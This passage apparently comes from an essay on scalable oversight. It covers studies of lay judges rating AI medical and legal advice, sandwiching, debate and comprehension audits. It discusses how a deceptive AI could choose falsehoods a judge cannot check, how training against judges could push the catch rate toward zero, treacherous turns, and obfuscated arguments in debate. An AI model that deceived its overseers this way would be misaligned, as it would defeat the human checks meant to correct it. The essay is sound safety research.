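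Patients do not always favor the AI, either. In *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages From Patients*, a patient panel rated replies to messages from people with cancer. On requests for general information, the panel trusted the chatbot about as much as it trusted the physicians. On medical decisions, it rated the chatbot's replies not trustworthy or only slightly trustworthy 49% of the time, compared with 7% for the physicians' replies. The panel also found the chatbot's replies less complete. People may notice when a reply lacks the detail they need for a decision, even if they could not spot a false statement in a complete reply.

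When asked in general terms, people also say they trust experts more than AI. *Large Language Models in the UK* (2026), a survey of the British public, found that respondents generally trusted language models less than experts, online search, or friends and family. The paper points out that people may still choose a source they trust less because it is easier to reach. Blind ratings cannot measure this effect, since both answers are equally easy to get.

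### Real problems and known answers

Unlike people taking a quiz, real users can ask somebody else before they act. Owens, Çetinkaya and colleagues (2026), in *Credible, Not Always Correct*, studied how Reddit users with real legal problems treat AI advice. A minority compared the answers of several AI models, and some posted the advice for other users to assess. Others acted on the advice because it looked like a lawyer's and reassured them. Comparing models has the weakness that Goldman saw in counting how many experts agree, since the models may all have learned the same outdated rule from the same websites.

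Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) also studied people with real problems in *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*. In this Google trial, 802 US adults talked to a chatbot before a doctor's appointment. Some used a version that followed a set procedure, asking about their health and drawing up questions for the doctor, and the rest used one with minimal instructions. Of the people who answered a survey afterwards, 73.8% felt prepared with the procedure and 57.0% without it. Clinicians who did not know which version they were reading judged 67.2% of the conversations comprehensive with the procedure and 50.6% without it.

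Patients and clinicians therefore preferred the same version, but Tan and colleagues found no significant correlation between the two groups' ratings of individual conversations. A group of patients may be able to tell which of two systems is better even if one patient's satisfaction is a poor guide to whether that patient got good advice.

The lack of correlation is limited evidence. The test was meant to detect correlations above 0.30, so weaker ones could exist. Only one clinician rated each conversation, and most of the ratings were high, which left little variation to compare. The patients also rated how prepared they felt, not whether the information was correct.

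Studies of people's real problems usually lack a known right answer. Tan and colleagues could ask only 59 people how their appointment had gone, and the Reddit users' disputes had no known right answers. Bean and colleagues' scenarios had right answers, but the participants were not ill. Shekar and colleagues' participants had to imagine being the patient. Someone in pain might read the answer more carefully, or might accept whatever is most reassuring. Researchers could get both real stakes and a known answer by asking patients to judge an AI's explanation of their symptoms before an appointment and comparing their judgments with the eventual diagnosis.

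In all of these studies, the AI was also trying to help, or at least had not been told to mislead. Its mistakes came from gaps in its knowledge or in what people had told it. A deceptive AI could choose the false statement a patient was least able to check and avoid asking about the one symptom that would reveal the lie. People may therefore accept deliberate falsehoods at a very different rate from an honest model's mistakes.

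### Newer models

Most of the AI answers that laypeople rated in these studies came from GPT-3, GPT-4 or GPT-4o, and newer systems have done better on legal questions. The law firm Linklaters' *The LinksAI English law benchmark (Version 2)* gave OpenAI's o1 model 6.4 out of 10, clearly better than earlier models, but advised against using it for English law without expert supervision. In a later study of legal research, reported in Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research study finds* (2025), AI tools scored between 74% and 78% and lawyers averaged 69%, though lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question. If the AI's advice is now right at least as often as a lawyer's, preferring it may be reasonable even for someone who likes it for the wrong reasons, but that person would still be no better at noticing when it is wrong.

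In medicine, test results depend partly on how researchers ask the question. Hua and colleagues cite a 2026 test in which ChatGPT Health recommended being seen within a day or two, instead of going to an emergency department, for more than half of emergency cases. *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026) tested five models on 17 cases of its own. The models chose the right level of urgency 63.6% of the time in a constrained exam format and 70.1% of the time when the messages read like a patient's. *Evaluating digital triage symptom checker with historical triage-related adverse events* cites a review in which laypeople deciding alone were right 47% to 62% of the time, although on different cases. Everyday wording did not seem to confuse the models, but researchers wrote the messages, so the models did not depend on patients to mention the important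 facts.

Hua and colleagues tested whether newer models ask for such facts. In July 2026 they gave three models, from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four cases that each begin with a harmless-sounding message. In one, the patient is vomiting and suspects food poisoning. Later messages reveal that the patient has diabetes and has skipped an insulin injection, which makes it a possible emergency. None of the models asked about long-term illness or medication in its first reply, and all gave advice suited to food poisoning or dehydration.

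The researchers then had a language model play the patient and answer only what the other model asked. The diabetes came up in one of three conversations before the patient mentioned the skipped injection. When the models were told to ask key questions before giving advice, they did ask first, but the diabetes came up in none of three conversations. The models did better with a patient whose calf had swollen after a long car ride, since the ride came up in all six conversations. In both cases, they recognised the danger once they had the facts.

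These few conversations with a simulated patient cannot show how often real patients run into this problem. But they suggest that a model can have enough medical knowledge to recognise an emergency and still miss it because the decisive fact never comes up. Neither more medical knowledge alone nor a patient who was better at judging answers would fix that.

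## What the expertise gap shows about superhuman AI and what it leaves out

People who supervise a superhuman AI will have nobody else to ask, unlike a patient who asks a chatbot about a swollen calf and could ask a doctor instead. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* (2023), a set of workshop slides, describes the goal as using language models to answer "factual questions no human could otherwise answer". Studies of lay judges can't include such questions, so what we can learn from them about superhuman AI depends on how closely a layperson judging a medical answer resembles a doctor judging an answer beyond what anyone in medicine knows.

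### Why the two situations look alike

Cotra's *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models* (2021), the post that proposed sandwiching, calls such work a "microcosm" of the long-term problem. A layperson can't check the premises of an argument about gallstones, and a doctor may be just as unable to check an AI's premises about a molecule nobody has made. Either may lack the words for what matters. They then have to rely on indirect signs, such as whether the AI contradicts itself. Because the AI is usually right, both will also be tempted to defer to it, and more so as it improves.

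A commenter on Cotra's post argued that for centuries people have had to oversee experts who know more than they do. A business owner who needs a contract knows roughly what it should achieve but doesn't know the law. The commenter expected an owner who was also a legal expert to get a much better contract, and thought that nobody had solved this problem in practice. No measurements support this claim, but in the example the owner also has to explain things that the lawyer doesn't know, which most of the trials leave out. Owners have some protection, such as the lawyer's licence and the threat of a lawsuit, but it depends on other lawyers who can recognise bad work, and a superhuman AI would have no human peers who could do that.

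### Knowledge that somebody already has

One objection to the comparison is that laypeople can learn what experts know. A lay judge who doesn't understand "early diastolic murmur" can look it up, and with enough years of study could become a cardiologist. No textbook explains what a superhuman AI has discovered, so future overseers would have a harder task than lay judges do now.

Textbooks are little use to somebody who has to decide within an hour. Web access was not enough for the skilled outsiders who tried GPQA or for the participants in Study 2 of *Confirmation bias*. Some of what specialists know is also tacit and isn't in textbooks. During a trial, a layperson therefore has nearly as little access to expert knowledge as if nobody had it.

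The lay judge's task is also easier because the model has read what experts have written, which this reply doesn't address. Another commenter on Cotra's post worried that getting good medical advice from GPT-3 might be too easy, since developers could train it further on expert advice. Cotra's rule against expert data forbids that, but the model had already learned from doctors' writing. A layperson who asks a question in several ways and keeps the answer that stays the same may succeed because thousands of doctors have written that answer down, whereas nobody will have written down a superhuman discovery. Researchers could get closer to that case by asking about results that a laboratory has established but not yet published, which the model would have to work out for itself.

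The need for an answer key also restricts the studies to questions that experts can settle. These may well be the questions with the clearest arguments, in which case people would judge unsettled questions less well than the studies' results suggest. Researchers could partly address this by using questions whose answers arrive later, as in Goldman's example of a predicted eclipse. For instance, people could judge an AI's prediction of how a clinical trial will turn out, and the trial's result would then serve as the answer key.

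That remedy isn't available for moral questions. A third commenter pointed out that people mostly agree on what makes medical advice good, but expected much more trouble with what an AI ought to do. If no group of people can serve as the experts, a sandwiching experiment can't be run.

### Concepts, breadth and better overseers

Patients and doctors both think in terms of blood, pain and infection, so a doctor can usually explain a diagnosis at least roughly. A superhuman AI might reason with concepts that have no human counterpart. Cotra mentions AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go that probably makes moves even top players could not reliably recognise as good.

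Novices lack concepts that experts have. The undergraduates who sorted physics problems by whether they involved springs or slopes did not yet think in terms of the underlying laws. A few more years of physics would have changed that, but perhaps no amount of teaching would give people a superhuman AI's concepts. Lay judges therefore face a milder form of the difficulty that the AI's overseers would face. If lay judges fail because they lack the experts' concepts, the overseers will probably fail too, but if lay judges succeed, the overseers still might not.

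A lay judge of medical questions is outclassed only in medicine, and can still do sums, notice an evasive reply and suspect manipulation. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) predicts that AI will surpass humans in all capacities soon after it matches them in general ability. It cites Go programs, which took about a year to go from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the best. If AI improves that fast in general, the period in which it outclasses its overseers in only some fields will be short.

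Progress may be less even than that. In a 2026 interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, Irving said that models are better at tasks with a clear test of success than at fuzzier ones, such as intuitive planning, but didn't think the fuzzier skills lagged by years. Overseers may keep some advantages for a while, but it would be unwise to count on those advantages lasting.

Other critics might say the studies are too pessimistic. The people who supervise a dangerous AI will presumably be specialists with months of training, good tools and strong motivation, rather than people paid a few dollars to spend seven minutes with a chatbot. The fact-checkers' success with misleading websites shows how much the right habits can help.

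Specialists can lose their skills, however. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not much faster on average. Bodkin and colleagues also quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". An expert who stops reading the AI's work may come to rely on the same indirect signs as a layperson.

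### A model that has learned what its judge accepts

Developers had trained most of the AI systems in the trials to please human raters in general, but not to persuade these judges on these questions. That makes the systems easier to oversee. Without such training, a model's mistakes don't depend on what the judge can notice, so a wrong diagnosis may come with a contradiction that the judge can spot. If developers instead reward the model whenever the judge accepts its answer, the mistakes the judge notices go unrewarded and become rarer, while the mistakes the judge misses are rewarded as much as correct answers. After enough training, most of the remaining mistakes will be ones the judge can't recognise.

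A simple calculation shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that a model could use any of $n$ arguments for a wrong answer, and that the judge would reject each of them with probability $c$, independently of the others. If the model picks an argument at random, the catch rate is $c$. If it has learned to predict the judge perfectly, it will pick an argument that works whenever there is one, so the judge catches the mistake only if they would have rejected all of them:

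$$\text{catch rate} = c^{\,n}$$

| Arguments to choose from | Layperson who rejects 70% of them | Specialist who rejects 95% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 95% |
| 5 | 17% | 77% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 36% |

No real model could predict its judge perfectly, and a judge who sees through one bad argument will often see through similar ones. Still, the judge's catch rate after such training could be far below the rate measured before it, and a better judge would only delay that drop.

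Irving told 80,000 Hours that a Go program trained only against an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that beat this opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. Irving, once a fairly strong amateur, noticed a similar tendency in his own play after too many games against weak players. A lay judge whose verdicts serve as the reward is in the same position as the weak opponent.

Wen and colleagues' 2024 study, despite its faults, and the 2025 GPT-4o update are examples with human judges. Both involved fairly ordinary training, and neither was an attempt to find out how far a capable model could go if its only goal were to persuade one group of judges.

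*Confirmation bias* explains that Roger introduced the term "open consultancy" in 2024 for a training set-up in which a model chooses a side, writes a justification and earns more reward the more it convinces the evaluator. Roger argued that other methods of oversight should have to beat a consultant trained this way. Kenton and colleagues, and later Recchia and colleagues, left out the training, and even this weaker version was hard to beat reliably. *Confirmation bias* also cites an experiment by Khan and colleagues in which the AI had to argue for an assigned answer, whether right or wrong. Judges agreed more often with more capable AIs and became less accurate, so greater ability alone can make an AI more persuasive when it argues for a wrong answer.

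A model might also behave well only while it believes that people are training or testing it, a possibility known as a treacherous turn. Cotra concedes that sandwiching was not designed to detect this, but expects milder forms of treachery to appear first, in models too weak to do much damage, and hopes that researchers will study them then. In the trials with lay judges, the closest equivalent is a model that argues for a false answer because the researchers told it to. Such a model has no plan of its own and no reason to behave differently after the experiment.

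### Flaws that nobody can find

Debate relies on one side finding the flaw in the other's argument, which isn't always possible. Irving told 80,000 Hours about experiments that Beth Barnes ran at OpenAI, in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who had not seen the problems. Some dishonest debaters won with a false argument so complicated that neither side could find the flaw in it. The honest debater could only say that something seemed wrong, and the liar could reply that the opponent should be able to point to any real flaw. Barnes had fixed other weaknesses in the rules but had not found a way to fix this one.

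Researchers call an argument obfuscated when it contains a flaw but has too many steps to check. If one of 200 steps is false and the honest side has time to check 20, it will find the flaw 10% of the time. A judge who accepts any argument that nobody has refuted will be wrong the other 90% of the time, whether the judge is a layperson or a professor.

Most studies of lay judges would not reveal this problem, because when researchers start from a known answer, or experts plant the mistakes, somebody on the honest side can usually say what is wrong. That resembles an AI that knows the truth and hides it, rather than one that is stronger than any human but has reached the limit of its own ability and can't find the counterevidence either. Irving thinks that any method of scalable oversight could have this problem at the superhuman level. Current models don't reveal it, partly because their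 debates break down after a few turns, whereas people can argue for hours.

UK AISI's *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* sets out what debate would need to reward a superhuman AI for the right things: a solution to obfuscated arguments, guarantees about how thoroughly the AI explores its options during training, and good human input. Studies of lay judges mainly provide evidence about the human input. The sketch covers only low-stakes uses, where no single mistake would be a disaster.

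### How far might the results carry?

Cotra hoped that the techniques would keep working at least slightly beyond the level of the best humans. If a technique helps people at several levels of ability in several fields, Cotra saw no particular reason for it to stop working when a model goes from slightly worse than the best humans to slightly better. Researchers could then do most of their work while experts can still check it. This argument is reasonable for small steps, but it applies less well to an AI that goes from slightly worse to far better within a year, as Go programs did.

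Eliezer Yudkowsky and Evan Hubinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) commented on a draft of Cotra's post. Yudkowsky was more positive than Cotra had expected and endorsed a summary of his view as "cautious relative optimism" compared with other work outside MIRI. But he wanted researchers who got a method to work with lay judges to list the conditions of the experiment that might not hold later. For example, the AI may not have been able to model human psychology in detail, and the researchers may have trained it only lightly against the judges. A superintelligent AI might also change the world so much that its training experience no longer applies.

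Yudkowsky also warned against testing too many times. If researchers revise their method whenever the experts find fault with the result, they may arrive at one that fools the experts too. Even without deception, if researchers test 20 useless methods that each have a 5% chance of looking successful, at least one will look successful 64% of the time. Researchers can reduce this risk by reserving some questions and experts for a single final test.

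Yudkowsky had more hope for studying the model's internals. GPT-3 evidently contained medical knowledge, but nobody knew where it was or how to make the model apply it. Understanding a model's internal reasoning might at least give people some warning of danger. Cotra was interested but doubted that existing tools, which resemble those of neuroscience, would help when a model uses concepts people don't understand.

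Hubinger worried that people trying to make a model give good medical advice would spend most of their effort on details of medicine. He preferred a more general aim, such as getting models to answer honestly to the best of their ability. Cotra replied that researchers might then concentrate on falsehoods that people can easily notice, and Hubinger agreed that this was a good point. Cotra's point is also a reason to use expert questions with any method.

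Irving is more doubtful than Cotra about extrapolating from weaker models. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he said that something is likely to change as models go from human-level to superhuman ability, and that all the current evidence comes from before that change. He recalled Sparrow, a chatbot he worked on at DeepMind in about 2022. It had learned to avoid racist remarks when answering factual questions, but after the team also trained it to write poetry, it would write racist poems. Irving accepts that better models generalise better, but he doesn't think people should rely on that.

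In August 2026, Irving and Yudkowsky debated for 90 minutes at the ILIAD III conference. According to gustaf's *Transcript* (2026), they began by taking turns to state beliefs and raising or lowering a hand to show how much they disagreed. Yudkowsky said that current human institutions, or any that closely resemble them, more or less cannot align superintelligence. Irving signalled strong disagreement. They later discussed scalable oversight in depth.

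Their disagreement is about what people can achieve, and Irving does not claim that the present methods are good enough. He told 80,000 Hours that nobody can yet prove any of them would work reliably, even in a simplified mathematical model of a superintelligent AI. Resolution, the research organisation he co-founded, looks for such proofs and also runs small experiments, each meant to capture one obstacle that might appear with superhuman AI. Studies of lay judges are experiments of this kind. They capture deference and missing knowledge well, but they rarely include training against the judge and mostly miss obfuscated arguments.

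Paul Christiano, who invented RLHF at OpenAI, is also doubtful. He thinks better graders will help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach has better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). These are personal judgements from people who know the field well, and no experiment with lay judges has come close to testing them.

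### Is a failure better evidence than a success?

Failure with lay judges seems to be stronger evidence about overseeing superhuman AI than success would be. If people can't supervise GPT-4 on questions about surgery, they are unlikely to manage with a far more capable system. Success would still leave open whether they could supervise that system.

The formula Goldman used for expert opinions shows when this is right. Suppose a method of oversight has an even chance of working on superhuman AI. How much a successful trial should change that estimate depends on how likely the trial was to succeed if the method would work on superhuman AI, and how likely it was to succeed if the method would not. The numbers in this table are invented.

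| Type of trial | Chance of success if the method would work on superhuman AI | Chance of success if it would not | Estimate after a success | Estimate after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy trial | 90% | 60% | 60% | 20% |
| Trial with careless judges or a poor assistant | 50% | 40% | 56% | 45% |
| Hard trial, with a model trained against its judges | 60% | 10% | 86% | 31% |

The usual claim is right about the easy trial, where a success raises the estimate by 10 points and a failure lowers it by 30. Bowman and colleagues' experiment was an easy trial because participants could beat the model without judging anything it told them. That advantage shrinks as models improve.

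In the second row, we can learn little even from a failure, because the participants may not have been trying or the AI may have been too weak to help them. For example, GPT-4's research lists failed in Study 2 of *Confirmation bias*, but they were mostly unhelpful, so the result is weak evidence about what people could do with better ones. Laypeople could also fall below the threshold of ability that Irving and Askell suspected debate requires, while specialists might not.

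The asymmetry reverses in the third row, where a success would be more informative than a failure. If laypeople could catch the mistakes of a model that had trained for months to get mistakes past them, that would be strong evidence that the method works, because a useless method would almost never pass such a hard trial. A failure would be weaker evidence against the method, since even a good one might fail. The strength of the evidence depends mainly on how hard the trial was.

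Failures also differ in how far they generalise. A finding that people trust an AI's wrong answers more after researching them concerns a human tendency, which specialists probably share to some degree. I expect it to carry over to superhuman AI much better than a finding about how people misunderstand Lojban grammar, which is specific to one language. Both kinds of failure lower the overseers' accuracy.

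### Specialists as the weaker party

Models already score above the expert baselines on several question sets, and in a few fields even the best specialists are now clearly weaker than AI. Researchers no longer need lay judges as a proxy in those fields, because they can observe how experts cope with AI that outperforms them.

Go is the clearest case of superhuman AI, but it is also one of the easiest to oversee. Professionals may not understand a program's move, but anyone who knows the rules can see who won. That result is an exact training signal however good the program becomes, so Cotra considers Go a poor example of the oversight problem.

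Mathematics comes closer to the real problem because a proof is an argument as well as a result. AI systems proved a number of open problems in 2026, and proofs came with computer-checked versions. A person or, often, an AI writes the theorem and its proof in a formal language, and a program then confirms that each step follows logically from the earlier ones. A mathematician can therefore know that a proof of many thousands of lines contains no false step without having to follow it.

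The program can't check whether the formal theorem is the one people care about. For example, the twin prime conjecture states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Someone might formalise it as follows: for every number $N$, there are primes $p$ and $q$ greater than $N$ that differ by at most 2. This would be equivalent to the conjecture if $p$ and $q$ had to be different, since two primes above 2 can't differ by 1. But the formal version allows $p$ and $q$ to be the same prime, so Euclid's proof that there are infinitely many primes is enough to prove it. The program would accept that proof, but a number theorist who read the statement carefully would object.

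Experts could therefore judge the statement, the definitions behind it and the importance of the result. They could also study the main idea, given time. They often could not confirm a very long proof by reading it, so the program did that for them. This division works because only the short part needs human judgement. Medical advice can't be divided this way, since no program can confirm that a treatment suits a patient.

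The success of machine-checked proofs is therefore weak evidence that experts can oversee a superhuman AI by judgement alone. Researchers could get better evidence by giving mathematicians AI proofs in ordinary prose, some with a subtle false step, and using the checking program as the answer key. The mathematicians would take the role that lay judges usually have in sandwiching experiments, and no human would need to know more than they did. A second version could use a model trained to write false proofs that mathematicians accept.

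Irving hopes to use the same advantage for research on oversight itself. He argues that AI can make fast progress on theory because a program can check the proofs. But people would still have to judge whether the assumptions of a theorem about overseeing superintelligence match reality, and the twin prime example suggests that the risk lies in that judgment.

### Auditing what people understand

AI research is another field in which specialists may become the weaker party. Bodkin and colleagues expect the volume of AI output to overwhelm human oversight long before the output is too difficult for experts. They note that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code. At Anthropic, Claude "leads" 26% of research and development work, meaning it completes most of a task from a general request while a person supervises. In leading open-source AI projects,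 Bodkin and colleagues found that people now write fewer review comments per line of code, and far fewer on code from automated accounts.

They propose comprehension audits, which test whether the people responsible for a piece of research understand it. An audit would work like this:

1. Independent auditors choose a contribution, such as a finished experiment or a change to how a model is trained. It may be the work of hundreds of AI agents, but the people who directed the work and accepted the results are responsible for all of it.
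2. The auditors study it and then question those people, much as examiners question a doctoral student about a thesis. Nobody may use AI help during the meeting.
3. The auditors grade the answers. Between them, the team must thoroughly understand the design, how the implementation behaves and how they did the work. They need good familiarity with the findings and the analysis. They don't have to explain why a model behaves as it does any better than the rest of the field can.
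4. If the team fails, it must stop developing the contribution, along with any release that depends on it, until it has put the problem right. Repeated failures would cost the unit its permission to release anything and force it to withdraw earlier releases.

Unlike the trials with an answer key, such an audit could detect deference even when the AI is right. A researcher who accepted a correct result without understanding it would fail the audit but get full marks in most of the trials. Expecting an audit may also make people more careful. Bodkin and colleagues cite 1996 experiments by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and showed less automation bias.

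However, people can understand an explanation without noticing that it is wrong. The psychiatrist who blamed a heart infection on drugs and stress had a coherent account and might have explained it fluently to an auditor. A team could likewise learn an AI's mistaken account of an experiment and pass the audit. A company could test how much protection the audits give by planting errors in some contributions and checking whether the teams that pass catch more of them than the teams that fail.

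Audits also depend on having enough human experts who can tell a good answer from a bluff. If an AI produced research that no human could understand, the research would fail every honest audit, and the company would have to stop using it or lower the standard. A company that kept the standard would use only research that experts can follow. It would not have to oversee superhuman work, but it would fall behind any competitor that used such work.
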